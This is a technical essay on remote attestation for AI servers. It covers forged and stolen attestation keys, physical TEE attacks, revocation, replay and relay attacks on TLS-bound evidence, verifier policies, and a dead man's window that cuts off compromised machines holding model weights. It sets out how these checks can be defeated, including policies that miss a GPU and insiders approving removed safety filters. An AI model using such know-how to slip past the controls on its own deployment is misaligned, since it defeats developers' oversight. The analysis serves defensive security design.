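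Forged hardware evidence can also compromise other signatures. In the framework by Spina and colleagues, the component that publishes verdicts creates its own signing key inside the TEE, and the hardware evidence authenticates that key. Someone who can forge the evidence can therefore make their own key appear genuine and use it to sign a PASS verdict. GPUs have separate attestation keys but depend on the main processor's TEE, so they are also vulnerable. SecurityWeek quotes researchers who showed that breaking the processor's attestation also broke the GPU's.

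A stolen key lets its holder imitate only one machine, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to a chip's identity. A verifier with a list of the chips it expects would reject a key from any other chip. But if the verifier accepts every genuine processor of the right model, one key leaked from any of them is enough to get past it.

Leaks can also start outside the chip. If the vendor keeps a copy of the secret, an intruder could steal that copy. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one, at least for the signature methods in common use today. Spina and colleagues require quantum-resistant signatures on the verdicts, but they note that the chip vendor decides how the hardware signs its evidence and that an operator cannot change this.

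Verifiers also assume that the vendor certifies only genuine devices. A bribed employee or a factory mistake could give a counterfeit part a real certificate. Its "registers" might then be a program that always returns the approved values, and a PASS would be no more reliable than one signed with a stolen key. The Trusted Computing Group says today's complicated supply chains leave openings for counterfeit components, though attestation makes them harder to pass off because the counterfeiter needs a certificate as well as a convincing chip. It also considers collusion less likely if the vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies. But cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, so one company may build the chip, certify its key and run the machine.

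If the measuring code is dishonest, the device is genuine and its key is safe, but the registers contain invented values. A PASS then identifies the machine but is not reliable evidence about its software. This code is sometimes loaded as firmware rather than fixed in hardware. Intel describes boot protections that rely partly on privileged firmware modules, which the processor's microcode authenticates before loading them. A bug in an authenticated module could affect every machine that has the module, whereas a leaked key affects one. However, the vendor can usually fix the bug with an update.

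The signing key and the hardware that protects it are easier to defend if attackers can't physically access the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers obtained attestation keys from their processors. A passing attestation from an affected processor is therefore weak evidence unless the verifier also knows who has had physical access to it.

How serious this is depends on the likely attacker. A cloud customer who fears outside intruders can rely to some extent on the data centre's guards, but the developer in the opening story can't, because the server is in the building of the company that shouldn't get the weights.

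### Who else the relying party has to trust

A relying party can check the certificate chain itself or use a service that checks it and returns a signed token. Spina and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path.

| Trust path | What lies between the chip and the relying party | Who the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon-rooted | Only the chip vendor's certificates | The vendor as manufacturer and certifier |
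| Provider-mediated | A cloud provider's credential or checking service | The chip vendor, and the cloud provider as operator of the service |
| Vendor-service-mediated | An online service run by the chip vendor | The vendor as manufacturer, and also as operator of the service |

Each service adds another way for a false pass to occur. A faulty service might approve evidence without checking it properly, and anyone who stole its token-signing key could approve anything without attacking a chip. A vendor-run service adds this risk even though the relying party already trusts the vendor, because a company that makes sound chips may still be bad at running a secure service.

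A vendor may also discontinue its attestation service, as Intel did with one that used a method called Enhanced Privacy ID. An operator that had tied a model's decryption key to such a service would have to switch to another method, or healthy servers would stop getting the key.

Spina and colleagues expect a customer who already works within a cloud provider's systems to accept all three paths, while an end user who never chose the provider would typically accept only the silicon-rooted kind. They do not rank the paths. An AI server may use a silicon-rooted chain for its main processor and a vendor's online service for its GPUs. Both checks have to pass, so the relying party has to trust everyone on both paths.

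Intel also lets customers build their own checking service. Intel says this suits networks that cannot reach internet services while running and organisations that do not want to outsource decisions about trust. These customers still need certificates for their processors' keys, which Intel's Provisioning Certification Service supplies. According to enclaive, a confidential-computing company, the same service distributes the lists of certificates that Intel has revoked. An isolated site can check signatures by itself, but it will miss any revocations made since it last imported those lists.

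### The vendors' position on physical attacks

Intel and AMD both responded to the 2025 research by saying their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel says its memory encryption does not cover physical attacks of this kind, including those on attestation keys, and advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position in October, after researchers extended the work to newer servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations, for the same reason.

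The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the newest attack outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, though these would probably be expensive. Intel's newer server processors have an optional memory-integrity mode that gives some extra protection against one of the attacks. Sakurai thinks a full fix needs changes to the processor's memory encryption, and considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

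Spina and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, leaving them to the cloud provider's site security. This is reasonable if the provider is trustworthy and the building is secure. But if the holder of the machine has a motive to defeat the check, the analysis leaves out the most important threat. A developer facing such a holder should probably not treat a PASS from a current server processor as strong evidence.

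### Revoked certificates, minimum versions and new keys

When a vendor learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate by adding it to a signed revocation list. Verifiers that have the list then reject any evidence that depends on that certificate. Sakurai points out that someone must first report the compromise, and that the vendor may take time to act. Someone also has to notice the leak, and the evidence won't reveal it because a thief's signature looks exactly like a genuine one. Revocation therefore works much better against a leak that researchers announce than against one that a careful attacker keeps secret.

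The verifier can respond to firmware flaws by raising the minimum version it accepts. Spina and colleagues set one minimum for the processor's firmware and another for the GPU's firmware and driver. A platform below either minimum gets a FAIL and loses access immediately.

Vulnerable firmware might report a higher version number than it has. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a vulnerability can cause a device to misreport its state. Keys that depend on the firmware version can address this, as long as code that runs earlier at startup derives the key and gives the firmware only the one for its own version.

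Suppose version 7 has a flaw, version 8 fixes it, and the verifier requires version 8. A server running version 7 can write "8" in its report, but it can sign only with the version 7 key. The certificate for that key shows the real version, so the server fails the check.

The same mechanism replaces leaked keys. If a thief has only the version 7 key, an update to version 8 gives the machine a key that the thief doesn't have. Updating doesn't help if the thief has the chip secret from which every version's key is derived. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained this root secret from AMD EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors, without physical access. Anyone with a chip's root secret could also calculate its keys for later firmware, so neither an update nor a higher minimum version would make that chip trustworthy again.

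Before using an Intel server, a buyer can perform a factory reset, a precaution Sakurai mentions. The reset replaces identity data that someone with earlier access might have copied.

### Proving who guards the machine

If physical access is the weak point, a verifier needs to know whose building the machine is in. Ordinary attestation evidence does not include this. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, adds it with a second certificate from the organisation that looks after the machine:

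1. The organisation reads the processor's unique chip identifier from evidence or certificates that the vendor has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. The verifier carries out the usual attestation.
4. The verifier then compares the chip identifier from the attestation with the one in the organisation's certificate.

If an attacker extracts a key from a server at home, the vendor's certificate still ties that key to that server. The server's identifier does not match any certificate from the trusted organisation, so the check fails. On Intel systems, the extra verification took a little over 5 milliseconds. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

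Other schemes pursue the same aim in different ways.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key for cloud providers | AMD, for a provider registered with it | AMD | Other organisations probably cannot use it. |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel | It depends on identifiers specific to Intel. |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations, through a shared register | Any with a registered chip identifier | Registration is laborious and requires a majority vote. |
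| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | The verifier has to trust that organisation's security. |

An ownership endorsement can remain valid after a machine changes owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) note in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that their format has no way to revoke an endorsement, so the expiry date is the only built-in limit on an outdated one. They advise short periods of validity and suggest renewing the endorsement whenever Intel issues new certificates after a security fix. However, Intel's generator sets a default lifetime of five years, so a company that sold a server after one year could leave behind an endorsement valid for another four. TEE Anchor includes a revocation list that the organisation controls, so the organisation can withdraw a machine without waiting for the chip vendor.

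None of these certificates tracks a machine's current location. If an employee carries a server out of the building, its certificate remains valid until someone revokes it. Guards also cannot stop an attack that needs no physical access, such as the one on EPYC Milan. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the trusted organisation's own machines.

### Revocation as a shutdown trigger

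Once a system needs a PASS from attestation to get its keys, revoking a certificate can shut it down. The number of machines that stop depends on how high in the certificate chain the vendor revokes.

Imagine a manufacturer with a chain like NVIDIA's and four factories, each with a single certificate authority and 25,000 trays in service.

| Certificate revoked | Trays that fail |
|---|---|
| One tray's attestation key | 1 |
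| One factory's authority | 25,000 |
| The authority above the factories | 100,000 |
| The root | 100,000, plus every other product that depends on it |

A thief who copies the private key of one factory's authority can certify any number of fake trays. Verifiers can't tell these certificates from the 25,000 genuine ones by their signatures. The manufacturer can leave the authority in place and let the fakes pass, or revoke it and cause 25,000 genuine trays to fail attestation even though their hardware and software haven't changed. If the manufacturer had kept a reliable record of the certificates issued before the theft, verifiers could use it to keep accepting the genuine trays.

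Legitimate trays could later return to service with new certificates. Their endorsement keys would help, because the TPM's manufacturer certified them and the theft did not affect them. These keys prove only that a TPM is genuine, so the tray's manufacturer would also need records of which TPM it put in which tray.

Raising a minimum firmware version has a similar effect. If the verifier raises it on the day an update comes out, every server that hasn't installed the update fails its next check. In Spina and colleagues' framework, one outdated GPU makes an entire eight-GPU server fail. An operator can install the update first and raise the minimum later, but until the minimum is raised, an attacker who exploits the old version still passes. The right delay depends partly on the cost of a mass failure, which can be very high for AI hardware.

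Revocation is slower than a stop command. It takes effect only after the verifier receives the new revocation list and checks the machine again, and the enforcement point acts on the result. If a verifier keeps using an old list for a week, a stolen key keeps working for that week, though honest operators also have that time to prepare.

The chip vendor thus has some power to stop machines that it sold years ago, whether it acts on its own judgement, by mistake or under a government's order. An operator can reduce its dependence on the vendor by running its own verifier and deciding when to import the revocation lists. But the operator could then ignore a revocation, so a model developer who doesn't trust the operator would want to control the verifier that authorizes the release of the weights.

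## Tying the evidence to one machine, one connection and one moment

Even if nobody has copied the signing key, genuine evidence can mislead a verifier. An attacker can replay old evidence that describes the machine before somebody changed it, or relay new evidence that describes a different machine. Either attack could let the altered server in the opening story get its key and avoid the shutdown.

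A signature proves that a particular chip signed particular measurements, but not when it signed them or whether the chip is in the machine at the other end of the connection. The evidence has to contain additional data to prove each of these.

### Nonces, timestamps and counters

Spina and colleagues accept three ways of showing that evidence is fresh: a nonce, a timestamp and a counter that only goes up.

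To use a nonce, the verifier has to reach the machine and wait for it to sign the number. The number must also be unpredictable. An attacker who could guess tomorrow's nonce could have the healthy machine sign it today, then alter the machine and send the saved result tomorrow.

A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. A server that started in March can sign a new nonce in October while its registers still hold the hashes from March. The verifier learns only that the machine has not restarted with different firmware since those hashes were recorded.

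With a timestamp, the verifier rejects evidence older than, say, five minutes. It doesn't have to send anything first, so the same evidence can serve many relying parties. But the attester needs a trustworthy clock that its operator can't set, and the old evidence still passes for up to five minutes after a change.

A counter gives each report a higher number than the last. In the framework by Spina and colleagues, a recipient that has seen report 41 accepts 42 but rejects 41 or lower. The recipient has to store the last number, and the attester has to keep its counter where nobody can lower it.

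A counter shows the order in which reports were made but not how old they are. Suppose an attacker intercepts report 42 at nine o'clock, alters the server at ten and delivers the report at eleven. The latest report the recipient has seen is 41, so 42 appears to be valid. The framework therefore has the sender sign a timestamp along with the counter.

Freshness also depends on who requests the evidence. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes an encrypted hosting service for AI models. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side sends a new nonce each time it fetches the service's encryption key. On Intel machines, an Intel service challenges the server and issues a token, which the customer's program checks later. The customer then relies on a check that Intel's service started, although the token is valid for only a few minutes.

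### Why a reboot cancels earlier trust

Altered firmware takes over a machine when it restarts, so a PASS from before the restart doesn't show what is running now. Spina and colleagues treat a reboot, crash recovery or TEE restart as a new session. The relying party has to discard all trust from the old session and require a complete new attestation.

The counter is another reason. Suppose a server restarts after sending 500 reports, and its counter goes back to 1. A recipient that insisted on a number above 500 would reject every honest report until the counter passed 500. If it accepted the lower numbers, someone could resend reports 2 to 500 from the old session.

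The component that publishes verdicts creates a new signing key each time it restarts, which helps to separate the sessions. Recipients have to check the new key's attestation before they accept anything signed with it.

An encrypted connection can also leave a client relying on old evidence. Most such connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, which opens each connection with an exchange of messages called the handshake. To save time, TLS 1.3 lets a returning client resume with a saved key, but the evidence may then date from the original handshake. Spina and colleagues suggest disabling resumption, limiting the saved key's lifetime to the reporting interval, or having the client ask for the current attestation status before it sends anything.

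TLS 1.3 also has a mode in which a returning client sends data in its first message. An attacker can record that message and send it again, possibly to a different server in the same pool. Spina and colleagues require services that depend on attestation to turn this mode off or reject the early data.

### Evidence from the wrong machine

A nonce doesn't prevent a relay. If the company in the opening story also owned an unaltered server, that server could answer the key service's challenge for the altered one. The signature, the measurements and the nonce would all be correct. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) credits research from 2006 with showing that using attestation alongside an encrypted connection is unsafe unless cryptography links the two. Without that link, the relying party can verify that an approved machine exists, but not that it is connected to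 one.

The usual link is a public key. Imagine a hospital that sends patient notes to a model on a rented server. The server creates a TLS key pair inside its TEE and keeps the private half there. Its evidence includes

binding = H(public key || nonce)

The hospital's program receives a public key during the handshake and has the nonce it sent, so it can calculate the same hash and compare the two. If a relay presents its own public key, the hashes differ and the program ends the connection. If the relay presents the approved server's public key, it can't complete the handshake because it doesn't have the matching private key.

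The comparison also works in the other direction. In the opening story, the server is the client of the key-release service, so the service would do the comparing.

The private key must have been generated inside the TEE, because a hash of the public key doesn't show where the private key is. The software that decrypts the traffic should also be inside. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, allow the key to be in the TEE while the rest of the TLS software runs outside it. They acknowledge that their binding doesn't secure the outside part, which a compromised host could control.

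### A match does not say which server

If many servers run the same approved software, a match shows only that the connection ends at one of them. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed two protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary TLS certificate, which names the server: Intel's RA-TLS (*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, 2018) and a proposal at the IETF. They found that an attacker could divert a connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE.

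If all those TEEs are sound, a diversion may do little harm, although the hospital might care which country its patients' notes go to. But a single compromised TEE could impersonate every other server running the same software.

Sheffer and colleagues recommend keeping the ordinary certificate and adding the evidence to it, which solves most of this. The certificate identifies the server's owner and the evidence identifies its software. Weinhold and colleagues want the two to fail independently, so that a stolen TLS key doesn't undermine the evidence and forged evidence doesn't undermine the certificate. Binding the evidence to a hash of the TLS public key doesn't meet that aim, because whoever steals the private key can pass off the approved server's evidence as their own.

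Spina and colleagues argue that committing to the public key is enough, since only the holder of the private key can complete the handshake. This is right as long as the private key stays in the TEE. But ordinary software inside the virtual machine usually generates the TLS key, which lacks the attestation key's special protection. A fault in the random number generator could also let an attacker predict the key without stealing it.

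### An exchange that survives a stolen TLS key

The remedy is to include in the evidence a value unique to the connection. In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client and server each contribute random values and calculate a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. Someone in the middle would have a separate connection to each, with a different secret for each connection.

Cocos AI, a platform for computing on confidential data, uses this in version 0.9.0 of its software. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe the exchange. With the hospital as the client, it goes like this:

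1. The hospital's program sends a **ClientHello** with its random values.
2. The server replies with a **ServerHello**, its **Certificate** and a **Finished** message, and the program answers with its own **Finished**. The connection is now encrypted, but the program holds back the patient notes.
3. The program sends an **AuthenticatorRequest** containing a nonce.
4. The server uses the TLS exporter, a standard function that derives new values from a connection's secrets, and combines the result with its public key. It then asks the TEE for evidence that contains this binding:

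   binding = H(public key || Exporter("Attestation", nonce))

5. The server returns an **Authenticator** message with its certificate and the evidence.
6. The program calculates the binding from its own copy of the connection's secrets. If the values match, and the signature and measurements are also correct, it sends the notes.

A thief who has the server's private key and sits between the hospital and the server can complete the handshake with the hospital and obtain genuine evidence over a separate connection to the server. The public key and the nonce match, but the exporter gives a different value in each connection, so the hospital's program rejects the evidence.

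TLS itself does not make the client wait for the server's evidence to be checked. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a client-side gate that enforces this wait. The gate lets the ClientHello through and holds everything after it, including the client's Finished message, while the evidence is checked in parallel with the handshake. It releases the held data if attestation succeeds and drops it otherwise.

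### What the formal analyses proved

Cocos AI changed its design after a formal analysis by Sardar and his co-authors. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated property. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

The protocol model covers a TLS 1.3 handshake in which the server attests to the client and the attacker may learn the server's TLS private key. It leaves out resumed connections and clients that authenticate themselves. It tests whether the client can be sure that the evidence belongs to its own connection at three levels: the shared secret, the keys that encrypt the handshake, and the keys that encrypt the application's data.

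All seven bindings tested for evidence sent during the handshake were insecure in ProVerif's analysis, even with the hash functions and the key agreement assumed to be strong. Four used a single ingredient: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, an early exporter value, or the server's public key. The other three combined some of these.

The results also suggest that evidence sent during the handshake can't reach the third level by itself. The keys for application data depend partly on handshake messages that come after the evidence, so those keys don't exist yet when the TEE signs the evidence. Evidence sent after the handshake doesn't have this limitation.

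The draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also records how developers responded:

| Project | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March; version 0.9.0 ties the evidence to the connection's secrets |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample implementation | Archived in July |
| An earlier IETF draft for attestation during the handshake | Withdrawn by its authors in July |
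| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July; the analysts still consider it vulnerable |
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September |

The analysts also consider Meta's system still vulnerable. They are party to a standards dispute, but several affected developers have confirmed the problem in their own products. Even a sound binding works only if the verifier enforces it. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two further advisories, both for verification code that did not properly enforce the link between evidence and connection.

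Sheffer and colleagues still propose sending evidence during the handshake. Their binding covers the ClientHello, the ServerHello and the server's public key, but not the shared secret. They say this binding prevents relays, assuming the private key never leaves the TEE, and acknowledge their design still needs formal validation. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that a binding without a shared secret can't prevent relays.

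Much of this disagreement is about whether a designer should plan for a stolen TLS key. Sardar and Sheffer both helped write *Separate but Together*, which did plan for one. Its protocol sends the evidence during the handshake but includes the shared secret in the hash. Sardar has also changed his mind about timing. In an earlier conference abstract, he favoured attestation during the handshake because it avoided an extra round trip.

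Weinhold and colleagues measured the delay from attesting after the handshake. It took twice as many round trips, and on an AMD server it more than doubled the connection time once the network delay reached 10 milliseconds each way. Their own protocol added about 5% at 80 milliseconds each way. But the extra delay occurs only once per connection, and a language model may take several seconds to answer. A system that has to repeat its attestation during a long connection also needs a way to attest after the handshake anyway. The extra round trip therefore seems acceptable for AI servers.

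The standard is unfinished. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the charter of an IETF working group, calls for evidence tied to a TLS 1.3 connection and for formal analysis alongside the drafting. By late September 2026 the group had adopted only a document on use cases, and the competing protocols were still drafts by individuals.

### Load balancers

A busy AI service usually puts a load balancer in front of its servers to distribute requests among them. Many load balancers decrypt the traffic and open a second encrypted connection to the server they choose. The hospital's program then receives the load balancer's public key, but the evidence contains a hash of the server's key, so the comparison fails even though every machine is healthy.

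An operator might drop the comparison to get the service working, but the program would then accept evidence from any approved machine, whoever was reading the traffic. This would replace a false alarm with a risk of false passes. Web firewalls and content delivery networks cause the same problem if they decrypt traffic, and Spina and colleagues say the constraint affects most real deployments.

They describe three repairs:

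| Repair | What the client can verify | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the encrypted connection without opening it | The server itself | The load balancer can't route by web address or inspect requests. |
| Encrypt the request a second time, with a key from inside the TEE | The server itself | Both ends need extra software, and no common standard exists yet. |
| Attest the load balancer as well | Only the load balancer's ordinary certificate | The client has to trust the load balancer to check the server. |

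Spina and colleagues recommend forwarding where possible, since many AI services need a load balancer only to spread connections across identical servers. Attesting the load balancer makes sense mainly when the organisation runs it. If an operator serves internal users over a direct connection and the public through a content delivery network, the two groups get different guarantees, and the operator should say so.

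Cohere encrypts each request twice. Each confidential virtual machine generates a key pair and includes the public key in its evidence. The customer's program checks the evidence, encrypts the request with the public key and sends it through the load balancer, which can route the request but not read it.

### Matching the processor and the GPU

A dishonest host could also try to combine reports from different machines. For example, it could pair today's report from its own processor with last week's report from a healthy GPU elsewhere. Both reports would have valid signatures.

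A shared nonce exposes this combination. The verifier sends one number, N, and each device's nonce depends on it. One way to derive them, with K as the server's public key, is

processor nonce = H("CPU" || N || K)

GPU nonce = H("GPU" || N || K)

The verifier calculates both values and rejects the pair if either report contains a different value. The labels prevent anyone from using one device's nonce for the other. Including K ties both reports to the same encrypted connection, but protecting against a stolen TLS key would again require a value from the connection's secrets. Spina and colleagues list a shared nonce as the defence against replay from one device to another.

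A shared nonce still doesn't prove that the two chips are in the same server. Anyone who learns the GPU nonce could send it to a GPU in another building and get a correctly signed answer. Timing the reply can set an upper limit on how far away that GPU is, but it can't show that the GPU is in the right machine.

The approved software in the processor's TEE has to close this gap. It should request the report over its own encrypted link to the GPU, check that the report comes from the device at the other end of that link, and refuse to load the model if it doesn't. In a server with eight GPUs, it should also check that the eight reports come from eight different chips. Otherwise, a report from a working GPU could be accepted in place of one from a faulty GPU. The verifier can't observe these checks and can only confirm from the processor's evidence that the software responsible for them, including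 the GPU driver, is the approved version.

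## How a verifier turns evidence into a pass or a fail

Once a verifier has fresh evidence from the right machine, it still has to determine whether the machine's state is acceptable. In the opening story this was easy, because the firmware's fingerprint didn't match the approved one. Real verifiers apply many rules to dozens of values, and whoever writes the rules and supplies the approved values largely decides which systems keep running.

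### One appraisal, step by step

Suppose the hospital's rented server has an Intel processor and two NVIDIA GPUs. Intel Trust Authority, the service that issues tokens for such machines, judges the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to a service at NVIDIA, as Intel explains. The appraisal of a GPU includes these steps:

1. Follow the certificate chain from the GPU's key to NVIDIA's root, and check that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any certificate in it.
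2. Check the signature on the evidence.
3. Check that the evidence contains the right nonce.
4. Fetch the reference values for the driver and VBIOS versions that the GPU reports, and check NVIDIA's signature on those too.
5. Compare the measurements with the reference values.
6. Apply the policy, which determines what combination of results is good enough.
7. Sign the result, so that the relying party can tell it from a forgery.

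A matching measurement is worthless if anybody could have written it, so the comparison counts only if the first three checks succeed. Intel's documentation includes a sample result in which one of two GPUs fails:

| Check | First GPU | Second GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Valid | Valid |
| Signature | Verified | Verified |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches |
| Secure boot | On | On |
| Driver version matches its reference list | Yes | No |
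| VBIOS version matches its reference list | Yes | No |
| Measurements match | Yes | No |

The second GPU's evidence is genuine and recent, but it describes a GPU that nobody has approved, so the overall result is "false". The result doesn't show whether an intruder or a careless technician is responsible. The operator can see from the separate entries which GPU to take offline.

Step 6 leaves the most room for judgement. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) lists several kinds of rule. A policy might require the exact hash of a bootloader, a firmware version within a range, or a kernel from a set of approved releases. It can also compare one part of the evidence with another.

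Two verifiers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. In another of Intel's samples, both GPUs pass, but the token marks the processor's firmware "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* treats that status as a warning for the customer to review. Under the framework by Spina and colleagues, firmware below the required minimum must produce a FAIL, not a warning.

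A policy can also pass a machine because it omits a check. Intel's sample policies require a good result from every GPU in the evidence, but none counts the GPUs. If a server with eight GPUs reports on only seven, the policy still matches even if the eighth is faulty. Spina and colleagues require the server to state its total number of GPUs, which helps if the software that counts them is also measured.

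### Cohere's two arrangements

The verifier can be in different places. Cohere uses the background-check model for its AMD servers and the passport model for its Intel servers.

On AMD hardware, the customer's program sends a nonce to the server, receives the raw evidence and appraises it on the customer's computer. In Cohere's design, this one program is both the relying party and the verifier. The only evidence it forwards is the GPU's, which it sends to NVIDIA. The program also signs a record of its verdict. Cohere says customers can use these records in audits but not as credentials elsewhere, because the customer's own program made them.

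On Intel systems, the server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which issues a signed token only if the evidence satisfies the policy. The server then presents the token to the customer's program, which checks Intel's signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the server's public encryption key.

| | AMD servers | Intel servers (passport) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the processor's evidence | The customer's program | Intel |
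| Who judges the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| What shows that the verdict is recent | The program's own nonce | The token's short lifetime |
| Where the policy is | In a signed public release that the program downloads | In Intel's service, with its name and hash in the token |

A passport is simpler for the relying party, which needs to check only one company's signature, and the server can show the same token to many relying parties. The drawback is that the verdict can become outdated before the token expires. Intel's sample token is valid for 300 seconds. If an intruder alters the server ten seconds after Intel issues the token, the token still indicates a PASS for the remaining 290. Policy changes can also take time to apply, because tokens issued under the old policy stay valid until they expire.

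The background check always uses the program's current policy, but its verdict can also become outdated because the program gets no information about changes between fetches of the encryption key.

Both arrangements also depend on NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel can't issue a token for a server with GPUs. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that avoids the call to NVIDIA's appraisal service, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

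According to Cohere, when a check fails, the customer's program refuses the connection and doesn't send the request. This protects that customer's data but doesn't stop the server, which can keep serving anyone who skips the check. A shutdown would still require an enforcement point, such as the key-release service.

Cohere's web app displays a green shield for each attested model. The company warns that the shield is only a status display, since nothing links it to the customer's connection. An automatic shutdown should depend on the signed verdict rather than a dashboard, because an attacker might be able to change a dashboard without touching the attestation.

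### Who supplies the reference values

Reference values usually come from the component's builder, who works out which hashes a machine with the correct firmware or disk image will report, then signs the list. Customers normally have to take these values on trust. Cohere tries to avoid this by publishing the source code of its server software and making the build reproducible, meaning anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. A customer can then calculate the expected measurements independently.

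A single reference value can cover a whole system disk. On Cohere's AMD servers, one register covers the kernel's start-up options, which contain the root of a hash tree for the disk. If someone changes a file on the disk, the file fails the server's check against the approved root. If they also change the root to fit the altered file, the register no longer matches its reference value.

Spina and colleagues divide control over the rules among several parties:

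| Evidence | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|
| Platform | The chip vendor and the cloud provider |
| Kernel and operating system | The platform vendor |
| Application containers | The application's operator |
| Runtime behaviour | The application's operator |

A tenant (an organisation that rents the infrastructure) cannot override the vendor's values. This rule guards against insiders. For example, an administrator at the tenant with valid credentials might install a modified kernel and add its hash to the tenant's list of approved software. The server would still fail, because the verifier checks kernel hashes only against the vendor's list.

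The verifier needs a reliable way to tell the two lists apart. One way is to give the vendor and the tenant separate signing keys. The verifier then accepts a kernel's reference value only if it carries the vendor's signature, which the administrator can't produce.

The rule does not protect the tenant's own components. The same administrator could approve an altered container or loosen the rules on runtime behaviour. This matters for AI because the filters and system prompts are probably among the tenant's components, so a person who can delete a filter may also be able to approve its deletion. Requiring a second person to sign changes to those values would make this harder.

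A model developer who doesn't trust the server's operator needs a different division of roles. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider defines who may run its models, and the key-release authority applies that policy. The developer in the opening story would want to require its own signature on the approved values for both the firmware and the safety filters. Otherwise, the company running the server could approve firmware it had altered.

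### Google's policy on the machine itself

Google stores a separate policy on each machine. Google's control system generates the policy from its records of the machine's hardware and intended software, and signs it. The machine therefore can't write its own policy, even though it supplies both the evidence and the standard for judging it.

A machine may have several roots of trust, for example one for the main processor and another for a network card. For each, the policy lists its unique hardware identity, the firmware it should run, the measurements expected at each boot stage and its location in the machine. An intruder who copied the policy from another machine would fail the check because the hardware identities would not match.

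An old policy is more dangerous because it can make outdated firmware pass. Suppose Google replaces firmware that has a known flaw and issues a new policy for the machine. An intruder could reinstall the old firmware and the old policy, and the measurements would then match a policy with a genuine signature. To prevent this, every policy contains a unique revocation serial number. When the intended state of the machine changes, Google revokes the old policy, and verifiers reject it even though its signature is valid.

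Google chose this design to keep its job schedulers running. A verifier gets the policy from the machine and already has the signing authority's public keys and the revocation list on its own disk, so it can reach a verdict even if every central database is offline. However, a verifier with an old revocation list will accept a policy that Google has withdrawn. Google can send out revocations quickly in an emergency, but its May 2024 description doesn't specify how quickly.

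### From separate verdicts to an overall verdict

A machine with several layers of evidence gets several verdicts, and an enforcement point needs to know what they add up to. Spina and colleagues set fixed rules for this in their decision matrix:

| Platform | GPU | Image | Kernel at runtime | Application at runtime | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | PASS or none | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS |
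| PASS | PASS or none | PASS | PASS | ALERT | ALERT |
| FAIL | Any | Any | Any | Any | FAIL |
| Any | FAIL | Any | Any | Any | FAIL |
| Any | Any | FAIL | Any | Any | FAIL |
| PASS | PASS or none | PASS | FAIL | Any | FAIL |
| PASS | PASS or none | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |

If any layer in use returns a FAIL, the overall verdict is a FAIL and the machine loses its access. The machine keeps its access after an ALERT, which only runtime evidence can produce.

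This difference makes sense because a firmware hash either matches or it doesn't, whereas behaviour varies. A model server that contacts a new address might be under attack or fetching a legitimate update. The ALERT verdict lets operators run the behavioural checks in a learning mode, which logs deviations so that operators can correct the profile before enforcing it. If an operator never leaves that mode, behaviour can't trigger a shutdown.

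Although the rules are fixed, the meaning of a PASS depends on which layers the operator chooses to use. The framework has three standard levels: hardware only, hardware and software image, or hardware, software image and runtime evidence. An unused layer counts as "not applicable" and doesn't affect the result. A server with a compromised kernel could therefore get an overall PASS at the lowest level and a FAIL at the highest. The framework requires the operator to disclose which layers are active, and a relying party should set a minimum level before it accepts a PASS.

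Under strict rules, one bad GPU can also make an eight-GPU server fail, even though the other seven could continue safely. Failing the whole server is a reasonable default for protecting secrets, since a single compromised GPU could leak part of a model. It is harder to justify if the fault is a missing reference value.

### The 60-second interval and the dead man's window

Runtime evidence is useful only if the verifier keeps receiving it. The verifier counts a machine as failed if it sends no report within a set period, called the dead man's window. Spina and colleagues recommend a window of twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds with their default interval of 60 seconds.

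These figures are recommendations in a public review draft by authors from MITRE and two vendors, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The draft includes no experiments to show that 60 seconds is short enough to catch real attacks, or that a window of twice the interval keeps false alarms acceptably low.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two figures interact. Suppose a server reports at noon, and an attacker alters its kernel one second later.

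| What the attacker does next | When the verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Lets the reports continue | About 12:01:00, when the next measurement shows the change |
| Blocks all reports | 12:02:00, when the dead man's window closes |

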